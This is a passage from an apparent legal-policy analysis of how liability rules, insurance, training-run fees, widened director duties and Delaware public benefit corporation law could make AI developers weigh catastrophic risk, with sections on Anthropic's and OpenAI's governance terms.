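Congress faced a version of this problem in the 1950s, when private companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because one accident could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and made them insure against it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, plant owners now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country have to contribute. Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum contribution at about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion for the 95 reactors the scheme covers. With the private insurance and a surcharge, the total exceeds $16 billion.

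The scheme provides far more money than any one operator's insurance could, and it gives every operator a reason to worry about the others. But it also caps what the industry owes. Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, objects that such caps shift risk from operators to nearby residents and taxpayers, and so amount to a subsidy. If the AI developer in the example lost no customers over the accident, a $16 billion cap would raise its break-even point from 2.2% to more than 100%, meaning that it would gain financially from releasing even a model that was certain to cause the catastrophe.

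Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, nevertheless takes the liability rules for nuclear power as a model for AI. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault but only up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Victims would be surer of getting something, so q would rise, but the most they could get would be lower.

Friedman's version has no such limit. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest, with the riskier ones paying more. He expects them to monitor one another and perhaps share safety techniques. They might also form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

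The developer that releases the dangerous model still loses only its own $900 billion, so its break-even point stays at 2.2%. Four competitors of the same size would owe the remaining $4.1 trillion, which is more than the $3.6 trillion they are worth, so one company's mistake would bankrupt the whole industry. The competitors would have a strong reason to stop the release but might have no way to do it, because they would need to inspect a rival's unreleased models, and companies that agree to hold back products can expect questions under competition law.

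Only the government can cover losses larger than the industry can pay. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. Weil points to the program that shares the cost of terrorist attacks with insurers. That program is limited to $100 billion a year, but Congress could raise the limit. Such a backstop compensates victims, but it makes developers more careful only if they pay for it in advance according to the danger they create. Trout notes in his paper on uninsurable risks that nuclear operators paid for federal protection according to each plant's maximum power output. This gave them no reason to be careful about anything except a plant's size.

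Trout would charge AI developers a fee for each large training run, based on the risk of disaster. To estimate that risk, the government would regularly survey independent experts and the developers. To encourage honesty, it would pay more for answers that were more common than the respondents had predicted. A developer's answer might not count toward its own fee. The fee would not depend on a near miss, a lawsuit or a surviving plaintiff, so in principle it could cover even the risk of extinction.

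It would also turn the disagreement about p into one about the size of the fee. For a $5 trillion catastrophe, the five estimates above, from 0.2% to 1.8%, imply fees from $10 billion to $90 billion. A developer that expected to gain $20 billion would go ahead only at the lowest fee.

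## Proposals to widen directors' duties

Strict liability, compulsory insurance and fees on training runs would all make an AI developer pay for more of the harm it risks, so even a board serving only stockholders would want more safety. Other proposals would change whom the board serves. A modest law might let directors consider outsiders' interests, which Delaware boards can mostly do already if they give a long-term business reason, while a stronger law would require them to. Neither law is likely to change much unless someone has both the right to sue and a reason to do so. If a statute told Northgate's directors to consider cyclists but let only stockholders sue, Ana, the injured cyclist, would still have no claim. Ben, the stockholder, could sue, but he would have little reason to challenge decisions that made the company money at cyclists' expense.

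### Liability for reckless banking

The two proposals that come closest to catastrophic AI risk concern banks, and both respond to the financial crisis of 2008.

The business judgment rule is partly meant to keep boards from being too timid. An executive whose job and savings depend on one company may turn down a worthwhile risk that diversified stockholders would want the company to take, and companies use stock options to encourage managers to take more risk. Armour and Gordon (2014), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, argue that this reasoning fails at a bank whose collapse would seriously damage other companies, because diversification no longer protects investors from the bank's failure.

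In their example, a bank's shares are worth $1 million in total. A manager owns half, and diversified investors own the other half along with $100 million of shares in other companies. A risky strategy has a 90% chance of earning $333,000 and a 10% chance of wiping out the bank, so its expected gain is about $200,000, split equally between the manager and the diversified investors. But if the bank's failure would also cut the value of every other company by 10%, the diversified investors face a 10% chance of losing $10 million. That is an expected loss of $1 million, against an expected gain of $100,000 on their bank shares.

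The bank's share price would still rise. Investors who sold their shares would give up the $100,000 and still suffer in a crash, so even investors who hated the strategy would have a reason to hold the shares. A manager who took the share price as investors' judgment of the strategy would conclude that they approved.

Laster later rejected this diversified-investor reasoning as a reading of existing Delaware law. Armour and Gordon used it to argue for new liability at a small group of companies, probably under federal law, so Gordon's agreement with Laster's ruling is consistent with their proposal.

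Some proponents of wider duties do not trust regulators to prevent harm to the public on their own, because a company that maximizes its share price may find it cheaper to lobby for weak rules than to obey strong ones. Britain's experience after the financial crisis supports this concern. Despite considerable evidence of mismanagement at large British banks, the authorities had brought proceedings against only one executive, Peter Cummings of HBOS. They fined him about $750,000, roughly a fifth of what he had earned in a single year.

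Armour and Gordon would instead make executives and controlling stockholders personally liable to the bank. Because both groups profit directly when the share price rises, a dangerous strategy would count as a conflict of interest. Executives would have to disclose the risk to an independent committee of the board, and the committee would have to review it properly. If either failed to do so and the bank lost money, the executives would have to return whatever the strategy had added to their stock-based pay, and controlling stockholders would have to give up the extra dividends and capital gains.

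Outside directors have less to gain from risk, and the greater danger is that they will not pay attention. They would be liable for negligence in overseeing the bank's risks, even when taking those risks was legal. In the Citigroup case, for example, the court would have had to ask whether the directors had watched the mortgage market carefully. Following the rest of the industry would not have been a complete defense, since every bank might have been careless in the same way.

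Bank directors have faced a stricter standard before. In 1880 New York's highest court held the directors of a savings bank liable for negligence, reasoning that such a bank was "liable to be wrecked by a breath of suspicion". This kind of liability became less important after the federal government began insuring deposits in 1933.

No director could pay for a financial crisis, so Armour and Gordon would base damages on directors' pay and limit how much of the bill insurance could cover. Even a modest threat could have a large effect, because directors are cautious with their own money while the company pays for nearly all the precautions. Suppose a director expects to pay d in damages, dislikes risk enough to treat that sum as larger by a fraction r, and bears 1/n of the cost of precautions. The threat then has the same effect as expected damages of

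n × d × (1 + r).

If a director owns 1% of a company and faces a 2% chance of having to pay $1 million, n is 100 and d is $20,000. If r is 0.5, the director would support spending up to $3 million of the company's money to remove that risk.

Under Armour and Gordon's proposal, stockholders could sue on a bank's behalf after any loss large enough to threaten its stability. The $6 billion that JPMorgan Chase lost in the "London Whale" trades might qualify if poor risk management contributed to the loss. If stockholders could sue only after a bank collapsed, directors would have little to fear, because governments tend to rescue large banks before that happens. Armour and Gordon say they are "far surer" of the problem than of their solution.

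### From banks to AI developers

Armour and Gordon also considered oil wells and nuclear plants, and found a weaker case for special duties there. Victims of an oil spill can sue for injuries and property damage, whereas most victims of a banking crisis lose only money and usually cannot sue. A bank's failure causes the crisis, while an oil company's failure would result from the spill. Governments also rescue banks but punish polluters. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US government hinted that BP might lose its drilling licenses, and by 2013 the company had recorded $42.7 billion in costs.

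An AI developer falls between a bank and an oil company. Victims of a biological attack could sue, as victims of an oil spill do, but could collect only what the developer could pay. Many victims of a cyberattack would lose only money, and Armour and Gordon mention that defective software could cause purely economic losses. A government whose hospitals ran on the developer's models might well prefer rescuing the developer to punishing it. On these points, the argument for a special duty fits the largest AI developers better than it fits BP.

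But the requirement that the company first suffer a large loss would work poorly for AI. A bank that takes reckless risks will often lose money on some of them without bringing down the economy, so a court would have losses to examine. An AI developer could take reckless risks and grow more valuable every year until it caused a disaster. Even the break-in at Hugging Face seems to have cost OpenAI little.

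A legislature could allow suits against directors after a serious safety incident, even if the company lost no money. Damages would depend on directors' pay, so a court could calculate them without a company loss. The legislature would probably also have to let a regulator sue, since few stockholders would bother if the company had lost nothing.

### A duty to the public

In *Misalignment* (2016), Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke, proposes that directors owe a "public governance duty" to the public as well as their duty to investors. It would apply to directors of financial firms that the government has designated as systemically important. Before taking a risk that could reasonably cause the firm to fail, they would have to weigh the benefits against the costs, including the harm to the public. They could do this informally, as they do with other decisions, or use a formula. Directors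 who followed the formula in good faith could still rely on the business judgment rule.

The formula compares the project's expected value to investors with its expected cost to the public. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of earning investors $50 million and a 20% chance of losing them $20 million, so its expected value to them is $36 million. If the project fails, there is a 10% chance that the whole firm fails with it, at a cost to the public of $500 million. The expected public cost is 20% × 10% × $500 million, or $10 million. This is less than $36 million, so the directors may go ahead.

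If the firm's failure would cost the public $1.5 billion, the expected public cost is $30 million. The project is still worth more than that to investors, but Schwarcz wants a margin of safety, so directors who went ahead might be in breach of their duty. Directors would estimate every figure except the cost of the firm's failure, which the government would supply, perhaps based on the cost of past bailouts.

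Schwarcz recognizes that stockholders have no interest in suing over harm to other people, so his model statute lets a government agency enforce the duty and lets any member of the public sue in the agency's name. That person would receive 15% to 30% of the proceeds if the agency took over the case, or all of them if it declined and the person continued alone. Americans already bring similar suits against companies that defraud the government. The statute would also protect employees who reported violations and require directors to report any they knew about. In a shorter version for the G20 governments, *Addressing Excessive Risk-Taking in the Financial Sector*, Schwarcz and Peihani suggest adding complaint channels that employees and others could use without going through management.

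The penalties would be light. A director would owe at most $250,000 for each prohibited risk, and insurance could pay all but 10% of it. A founder with $1 billion of stock would barely notice losing $25,000. Armour and Gordon's proposed rule for executives would have more effect on such a founder, because the amount they had to return would grow with the gain. The business judgment rule would also still protect directors who used "at least slight care" in weighing the harm, so mainly those who made almost no effort would be liable.

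Still, the duty could change an AI developer's decision. The previous section's $900 billion company stood to gain $20 billion from a release that might cause a $5 trillion catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the release is worth about $11 billion to stockholders and has an expected cost to the public of $50 billion. Delaware law would let the board release the model, but Schwarcz's test would not. If the chance is 0.1%, the figures are about $19 billion and $5 billion, so the release would pass Schwarcz's test.

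Schwarcz limited the duty to financial firms, so a legislature would have to redraft it for AI. It could use the revenue and computing thresholds in California's SB 53 to decide which developers to cover. It would also have to drop the condition that the risk might cause the firm to fail, because a model could help kill thousands of people without bankrupting a rich developer.

Governments know roughly what it costs to rescue a bank, but there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate either the cost or the odds. If the true chance is 1% but a board honestly believes it is 0.2%, the release will appear to the board to be worth $18.2 billion to stockholders and to cost the public $10 billion, which might be a wide enough margin for the duty to allow it. The duty would stop directors who knew the danger was too great or had never asked about it, but it would do little about directors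 who had asked and been given a wrong estimate.

### Duties to everyone the company affects

Other reformers would have directors consider all of a company's stakeholders, whether or not a catastrophe is possible. Pennsylvania passed the first "constituency statute" in 1983, at a time of hostile takeovers, and more than 30 states followed, though Delaware did not. These laws typically let directors consider employees, customers, suppliers, creditors and local communities, particularly when somebody wants to buy the company. Nearly all of them make this optional, and they generally give these groups no right to sue.

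In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita examined more than 100 private-equity buyouts of companies covered by these statutes. The boards had bargained for higher prices for stockholders and for benefits for executives and directors. They had made very little use of their power to protect other people, and the few protections they obtained were mostly cosmetic.

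A sale is a severe test because many of the directors are about to leave and stockholders usually have to approve the deal. Boards may be more generous in ordinary years. But states passed these laws mainly because of takeovers, and a company's leaders are unlikely to sacrifice profit more readily when they expect to keep their stock and jobs. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on permission alone, but weaker evidence about mandatory duties.

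Britain's Companies Act of 2006 requires directors to "have regard" to employees, the community and the environment, but only while promoting the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental group that owned 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court in London for permission to sue the oil company's directors over their climate strategy. The judge refused, partly because weighing such considerations was a commercial decision for the board. Iceland's law appears to go further, requiring managers of at least some financial firms to act in the interests of "the entire economy" as well as of shareholders, according to Schwarcz.

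U.S. Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the Accountable Capitalism Act in 2018, but Congress never voted on it. The bill would have required companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain a federal charter. Their directors would have had to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company materially affected, and employees would have elected at least 40% of the board. The government could have revoked the charter of a company that engaged in repeated and egregious illegal conduct. However, only the company or its stockholders could have sued over the new balancing duty.

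In 2020 Leo Strine, the Oxford professor Colin Mayer and the Dutch lawyer Jaap Winter also argued that the law should require large companies to take on duties like those of a public benefit corporation. Directors' responsibilities would then extend to the people their company affects, but directors would not be asked to serve stockholders as owners of the whole market.

Either plan would change more at Alphabet or Meta than at Anthropic or OpenAI, which are already public benefit corporations. The employee directors in Warren's plan might make the most difference, because staff are often the first to know about a dangerous model. But AI developers pay many employees partly in stock, so those directors might also want a higher share price.

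Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel pressed the classic objection to stakeholder duties, which is that they leave managers accountable to no one. A board that must balance everybody's interests can defend almost any decision. An AI developer's directors could justify releasing a model by pointing to the patients it might help cure, or withholding it by pointing to the people it might endanger. They could also cut the safety budget and say they were protecting jobs. The objection is much weaker against Schwarcz's duty, because he singles out one kind of harm and tells directors how to compare it with profit.

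### Proposals written for AI

Most recent proposals about directors and AI concern companies that use the technology. Montagnani and Passador present "AI due care" as an interpretation of the existing duty of care, not a new duty, and they concentrate on hiring and lending systems. They would expect directors to understand a system well enough to ask useful questions, to look for risks before and after the company starts using it, and to check that it treats people fairly. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI system gradually moves a company's staff out of rural areas because this improves its efficiency figures, and the board is pleased with the profits and never asks who is worse off.

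Their main argument also applies to AI developers. Courts defer to directors on the assumption that they have exercised judgment, and a board that simply accepts a machine's recommendation has not. A developer's board might approve a new model because tests run by an older model found no problems. Under AI due care, the directors would have to ask how reliable those tests were and whether any person had checked them. But a board that understood that a release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, and accepted that risk for the stockholders' sake, could still satisfy this standard.

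Michael Siebecker, a law professor at the University of Denver, thinks traditional fiduciary duties cannot keep up with AI. In *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he recommends broad principles such as transparency, human oversight and public participation. Companies might, for example, set up advisory committees to assess AI's social effects. He does not explain who could sue a board that ignored its committee.

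Another post, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI*, proposes that boards use advanced data analysis to spot harm to workers, consumers and communities, which is often an early warning of trouble for the company. Directors who made a good-faith effort to do this would have a safe harbor from liability. The proposal would suit harms that start small, such as a chatbot injuring a few users before it injures many, but it would be less useful against a disaster that came without smaller accidents first.

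Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) deals with a more extreme danger, AI systems that improve themselves. It argues that the existing duty of oversight can apply to companies that build such systems without adequate monitoring. Monitoring is expensive and experts are scarce, so a company that does without it is rationally choosing to save money. The article treats this as a sign that the failure is deliberate, which would make bad faith easier to prove.

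The argument would probably also apply to ordinary decisions to save money, most of which the business judgment rule exists to protect. SolarWinds' directors won partly because the court regarded spending on cybersecurity as a business decision. A plaintiff would have a better case if the developer had promised the monitoring in its published safety framework, because directors who knowingly abandoned the monitoring would then be breaking SB 53.

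Some of the people most worried about catastrophe have looked for remedies outside company law. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. In *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'*, Hinks (2023) reported that Tallarita, one of the scholars who studied the private-equity sales, argued that governments must step in because it would be too late for a board to act once an AI system had become uncontrollable.

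Strine (2025) discusses the regulation and internal governance of companies that use and sell AI. He begins with regulation and again warns against letting corporations undermine it. The risk that they will is also the best reason to change directors' duties.

### Judges, directors and the choice of state

To enforce a wider duty, judges might have to decide how large a chance of catastrophe is too large. They can study earlier crises when a case is about banks, but in a case about AI they would have only experts who disagree. Schwarcz's formula reduces this problem, because a judge could check that the directors had made the comparison in good faith without redoing it.

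But directors can follow a procedure without thinking. Montagnani and Passador worry about what the sociologist Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which paperwork replaces judgment. Northgate could hire a consultant known for low estimates, report a risk of 0.1%, and release the model. A legislature could make this harder by requiring boards to use an estimate from independent experts, much as Trout proposes for his fee on training runs.

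Armour and Gordon would let judges be stricter with directors. They think hindsight, which courts usually try to avoid, can be useful when a whole industry has grown so careless that its normal practice is a poor guide to what directors should have done. This approach might work after a serious but limited accident.

Personal liability could also drive good people off boards. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railcars, liable for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting. The ruling alarmed many directors, and in 1986 the state legislature responded by allowing exculpation clauses. A rule that exposed an outside director to billions of dollars in damages would probably provoke a similar reaction.

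Both banking proposals avoid this by limiting what directors would owe. Congress has already accepted this idea in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets the government recover up to two years' pay from negligent directors and senior executives when it takes over a large, failing financial company. Nobody had tested this power when Armour and Gordon wrote.

Even limited liability could make directors too cautious. In the formula above, a director who owned no shares would bear almost none of the cost of precautions, and so would spend almost any amount of the company's money to avoid a small personal loss. If this delayed a model that sped up medical research, patients would suffer along with stockholders. This is a reason to confine such a duty to the few decisions that could lead to a catastrophe.

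A state that adopted a wider duty by itself would probably lose companies. Managers would want to leave, and stockholders who looked only at the share price might agree, because a company that had to consider harm to others would be worth less to them. Armour and Gordon suggest that the threat of a federal law might push Delaware to act, since companies that left to avoid a new state duty would risk provoking Congress. However, Delaware's 2025 reforms loosened its rules for insiders.

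Companies could not escape a federal duty by moving to another state. The Federal Reserve already supervises the largest banks and requires them to have risk committees. Schwarcz thinks it might be able to order those committees to consider harm to the public without a new statute. No federal agency supervises AI developers in the same way, so Congress would have to create the duty and choose who would enforce it.

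## Public benefit corporations and who can enforce their promise

A state that imposed a wider duty on every company would probably drive some away, but it can safely offer that duty as an option. Delaware has done this since 2013 with the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the form. Directors of a PBC must consider people like Ana, the cyclist in the Northgate example, but she cannot sue them if they don't.

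### Three interests and no fixed weights

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* has eight sections, and the rest of Delaware company law applies wherever they don't change it. PBC directors therefore owe the usual duty of oversight and may not knowingly break the law for profit. A stockholder with a single share can ordinarily sue directors who breach either duty.

The charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The term is loosely defined as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders. Making AI less dangerous and selling cheap eyeglasses would both qualify.

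Section 365(a) then requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. The last two can differ. If an AI developer's stated benefit is curing disease and noise from its data center keeps a town awake, the board must consider the town for its own sake, even though the town has nothing to do with the cure. An ordinary corporation's board may spend money on quieter fans only if it thinks this will eventually help stockholders.

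The statute does not specify how much weight each interest gets, so the board could discuss the town at length and then leave the fans running. Under section 365(b), directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as a business judgment rule written into the statute.

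The same subsection rules out claims by the public. Directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person would gain from the public benefit or suffers from the company's conduct. Section 367 also bars any suit to enforce the balance unless the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The balance is mandatory, but only stockholders can enforce it, and the money the company would be spending on other people is theirs.

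The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the public benefit. The board sets the objectives and decides how to measure progress, and the company assesses its own success. It does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

Delaware loosened its rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2020. The original rules required a PBC to get approval from two-thirds of each class of stock before giving up its status or changing its stated benefit, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the 2020 amendments abolished the supermajority vote for becoming or ceasing to be a PBC, along with dissenting stockholders' right to have a court value their shares. This made it easier for companies both to become PBCs and to stop being PBCs. Holders of 34%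 of one class of stock could once have blocked a company from giving up PBC status, but now the board and a simple majority of the votes can approve the change, unless the charter requires a larger vote.

The amendments also gave directors more protection. Unless the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance the three interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of exculpation if the director has no conflict of interest. At a company with an exculpation clause, such a director would owe no damages even for ignoring the public benefit completely. A stockholder could still seek a court order, such as one requiring the board to reconsider a decision.

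### The first ruling on PBC directors

MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash in January 2025. Two investment funds that had already lent it about $109 million and owned a quarter of its stock offered $20 million more. In return, they wanted the right to convert their loans into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round in 2021. Converting the loans would raise their stake to almost 85%. Stockholders with more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but never got one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal, and a group that owned nearly 30% of the stock sued.

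When directors of an ordinary corporation agree to a deal that transfers control, they have a *Revlon* duty to get stockholders the best price. The Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026) that this duty does not bind PBC directors, because the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. If Northgate were a PBC, its board could choose the careful bidder's $48 a share over the $50 it had to accept in the earlier example.

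Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook left open whether courts should still review such deals for reasonableness, because the plaintiffs lost under section 365(b) anyway. They conceded that the committee was independent and complained mainly that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Cook reasoned that PBC directors must inform themselves about three interests, so a complaint about price alone was not enough. And a sensible person could have approved the deal, since MPower received cash it urgently needed.

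The ruling leaves unclear what a future plaintiff would have to show. Read literally, one passage seems to require evidence that the directors neglected all three interests. That would protect a board that studied its profits carefully but never asked about public safety, which would defeat the purpose of the statute. Cooley seems to read the ruling as less protective of directors, since it warns boards that a record showing only a search for the best price could leave them exposed. On that reading, a stockholder who could show that an AI developer's board never looked into the danger to the public would have a better case than MPower's investors did.

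The court never examined whether the committee had considered students. Cooley points out that MPower won because the plaintiffs had not properly alleged a failure to balance, not because the record showed any balancing. Cook thought a plaintiff might conceivably prove bad faith by showing that directors had "utterly failed to attempt to" balance, but noted that the statute seems to rule out damages even then.

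Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe the ruling as the first on the fiduciary duties of PBC directors. Cook dismissed the suit, so 13 years after the form was created, no written Delaware decision had enforced the balancing duty. The plaintiffs in this case were investors who wanted better terms for themselves. The ruling is good evidence that PBC status protects directors from stockholders' claims, but it gives little reason to think the status also stops directors from harming the public.

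### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic warns investors on the cover of its October 2026 prospectus that it has a "novel" governance structure and must balance their financial interests against its public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. The public benefit named in its charter is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains in the long run. The wording was different in the company's 2021 charter, which referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI.

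A purpose this broad gives directors wide discretion. They could release a model early because it might speed up medical research, or hold it back because it might help someone make a weapon. Either decision would serve humanity's long-term benefit on some view of the facts. Cooley advises companies to define their public benefit precisely, because directors with a vague one will struggle to show whose interests they considered. A vague purpose is at least as much of a problem for plaintiffs, who have to show that the board got the balance badly wrong.

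The experts who spoke to the Associated Press shortly before the listing, in a story carried by ABC News, were also doubtful. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink their safeguards as they faced more competition, for example from Chinese models with fewer restrictions. She also worried that people in Silicon Valley are so sure their work is good for humanity that they may not ask the right questions about it. A board that sure of itself could be sincere and still strike the balance badly, and section 365(b) would protect it.

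Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it barely covered the risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus about those. This imbalance is unsurprising, because a prospectus exists to inform investors. But the biennial report required by the PBC statute doesn't fill the gap, because it also goes only to stockholders unless the company chooses otherwise.

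Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, was more hopeful about disclosure. He told the Associated Press that a listed company faces many more questions and has reason to answer them, both because securities law requires it to and because it wants investors' trust. He thought such disclosure could be as effective as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure.

Listing also made the balancing duty much easier to enforce. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price, plaintiffs would together need about 20,600 shares to reach the $2 million minimum. If Anthropic had stayed private at a value of $1.5 trillion, they would have needed 2% of the stock, worth $30 billion.

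Many pension funds could meet the $2 million minimum alone, and 2,000 people with $1,000 of shares each could meet it together. A nonprofit worried about AI safety could buy shares to hold the board to its promise. But to bring a derivative suit, it would have to own the shares before the decision it objected to. Investors who thought Anthropic was spending too much on safety could also sue, because stockholders' financial interests are among those the board must balance. They would need to meet the same minimum, and directors would have the same protection.

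Anthropic has never treated public benefit corporation (PBC) status as sufficient. In its account of the trust that elects some of its directors, Anthropic calls PBC status a "baseline" and explains that it lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public.

### Other listed companies

The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to do so soon. They include Warby Parker, which sells glasses, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems. All the listed PBCs are much smaller than Anthropic. Veeva went public in 2013 as an ordinary corporation and became a PBC in 2021, after Delaware had made conversion easier. Its stockholders gave the approval that the change required, so investors in a listed company do not always resist the form, even though it gives the board more freedom from them.

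This and Anthropic's record share sale are evidence that investors will accept the form, but not that it changes what companies do. Investors may accept a promise because they value it, or because they expect it to cost them very little. Companies that sell glasses, insurance and business software have not tested the form as AI might, because they rarely have to choose between a large part of the company's value and the safety of strangers. Even an excellent record among them would therefore be weak evidence about how an AI developer would act when facing that choice.

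### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to turn its business into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, investigated the plan. OpenAI changed it so that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC in October 2025.

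Neither attorney general objected to the final version, but both attached conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) provides that OpenAI Group's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest", on safety and security issues. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same condition.

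If a safety measure would cost Anthropic $50 billion, its directors must weigh that loss to stockholders against the good the measure would do. OpenAI's directors must disregard stockholders' losses when deciding on such a measure. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had fought the original plan, counted 20 concessions and called this requirement the most important. The coalition still thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's charitable mission.

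The other conditions support this rule. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. OpenAI Group must publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission, whereas the PBC statute requires only a private report every two years. OpenAI Group's senior staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and the nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the mission or in control of the company.

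OpenAI's charter rule relies on section 141(a), the provision that Laster suggested a company could use to redirect its directors' duties, and is a rare working example of that idea. A stockholder could argue that the rule conflicts with section 365(a), which requires PBC directors to balance three interests and makes no exception for safety. Where the PBC statute differs from the rest of company law, the PBC statute prevails. OpenAI could answer that section 141(a) lets a charter change how the board exercises its authority, and that giving the mission priority on one kind of question is a lawful way to balance the interests. OpenAI's answer seems stronger because the statute gives boards so much freedom, but no court is known to have ruled on the question.

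### A public official who can sue

Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. California's attorney general can therefore go to court without owning shares, persuading a board or showing that OpenAI has lost money. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", but the PBC statute gives humanity no representative.

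It is less certain how far the attorneys general could challenge a particular decision. If OpenAI's directors released a model because a delay would hurt the share price, and recorded that reason in their minutes, California would argue that they had broken the rule. OpenAI might reply that it had promised only that the charter would *contain* the rule, which it does, and that a breach of the charter is a matter for Delaware company law. Accepting that argument would make the condition nearly worthless, so a judge might well reject it.

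If the judge accepted it, officials could still put pressure on the nonprofit, whose directors owe their duties to the mission and its public beneficiaries. The officials could argue that those directors had failed the mission by leaving OpenAI Group's board in place. This route is slower and requires showing that the nonprofit's directors breached their own duties. Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face break-in rests on claims he could have brought against a company that had made no such promise.

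The rule also has gaps a determined board could use. The memorandum doesn't define a safety or security issue, so directors might treat the date of a release as a commercial question. The mission covers AI's benefits as well as its dangers, and a director could sincerely believe that releasing a model sooner would help humanity more. The rule bars directors from rejecting a safety measure because it would make stockholders poorer, but they could argue that the mission itself requires revenue, because OpenAI needs it to stay ahead of less careful competitors.

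### A measure that costs a tenth of the company

A hypothetical decision shows how the three sets of rules differ. A company worth $500 billion has finished a new model and could delay its release for a year while it rebuilds its containment. The delay would cost the company $50 billion, but it would reduce stockholders' expected losses from accidents by $20 billion and expected harm to the public by $200 billion. No statute requires the delay. The directors accept these figures and see no other long-term benefit to the company, so they expect the delay to leave stockholders $30 billion worse off.

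| | Ordinary corporation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors must | Pursue stockholders' long-term interests | Weigh stockholders' loss against the public's interests and the stated benefit | Consider only the mission |
| They may | Release the model | Delay or release | Release only if they think this serves the mission |
| They may not | Delay while conceding that stockholders will never benefit | Leave the public's interests out of the decision | Treat stockholders' loss as a reason to release |
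| Who could sue | Any stockholder, on the company's behalf | Stockholders with $2 million of shares | Stockholders with 2%, and probably state attorneys general |

The directors of the ordinary corporation are in difficulty only because they have conceded that the delay would never pay for itself. The business judgment rule would protect them if they released the model.

Anthropic's directors could vote for the delay and openly admit that stockholders would never get the $30 billion back. An investor who sued would have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would give up $30 billion to spare other people $200 billion of harm. The same protection would cover a vote to release the model if the directors had studied the danger. Owning Anthropic stock would not by itself count as a conflict, even though a release would make directors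 who own it richer. The PBC form therefore helps directors who want to be careful, but it requires little more than an informed discussion from those who don't.

Only OpenAI's directors would, at least in principle, have to choose the delay if they thought it was better for humanity, whether it cost stockholders 1% of the company or 10%. Stockholders might need to hold 2% of the company to enforce this duty, a stake worth about $10 billion at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of roughly $500 billion. Few investors hold that much. The largest were Microsoft, with a stake of $135 billion, and OpenAI's nonprofit, with $130 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A smaller stockholder could argue that the minimum does not apply, because the suit would enforce OpenAI's charter and not the statute's balancing requirement.

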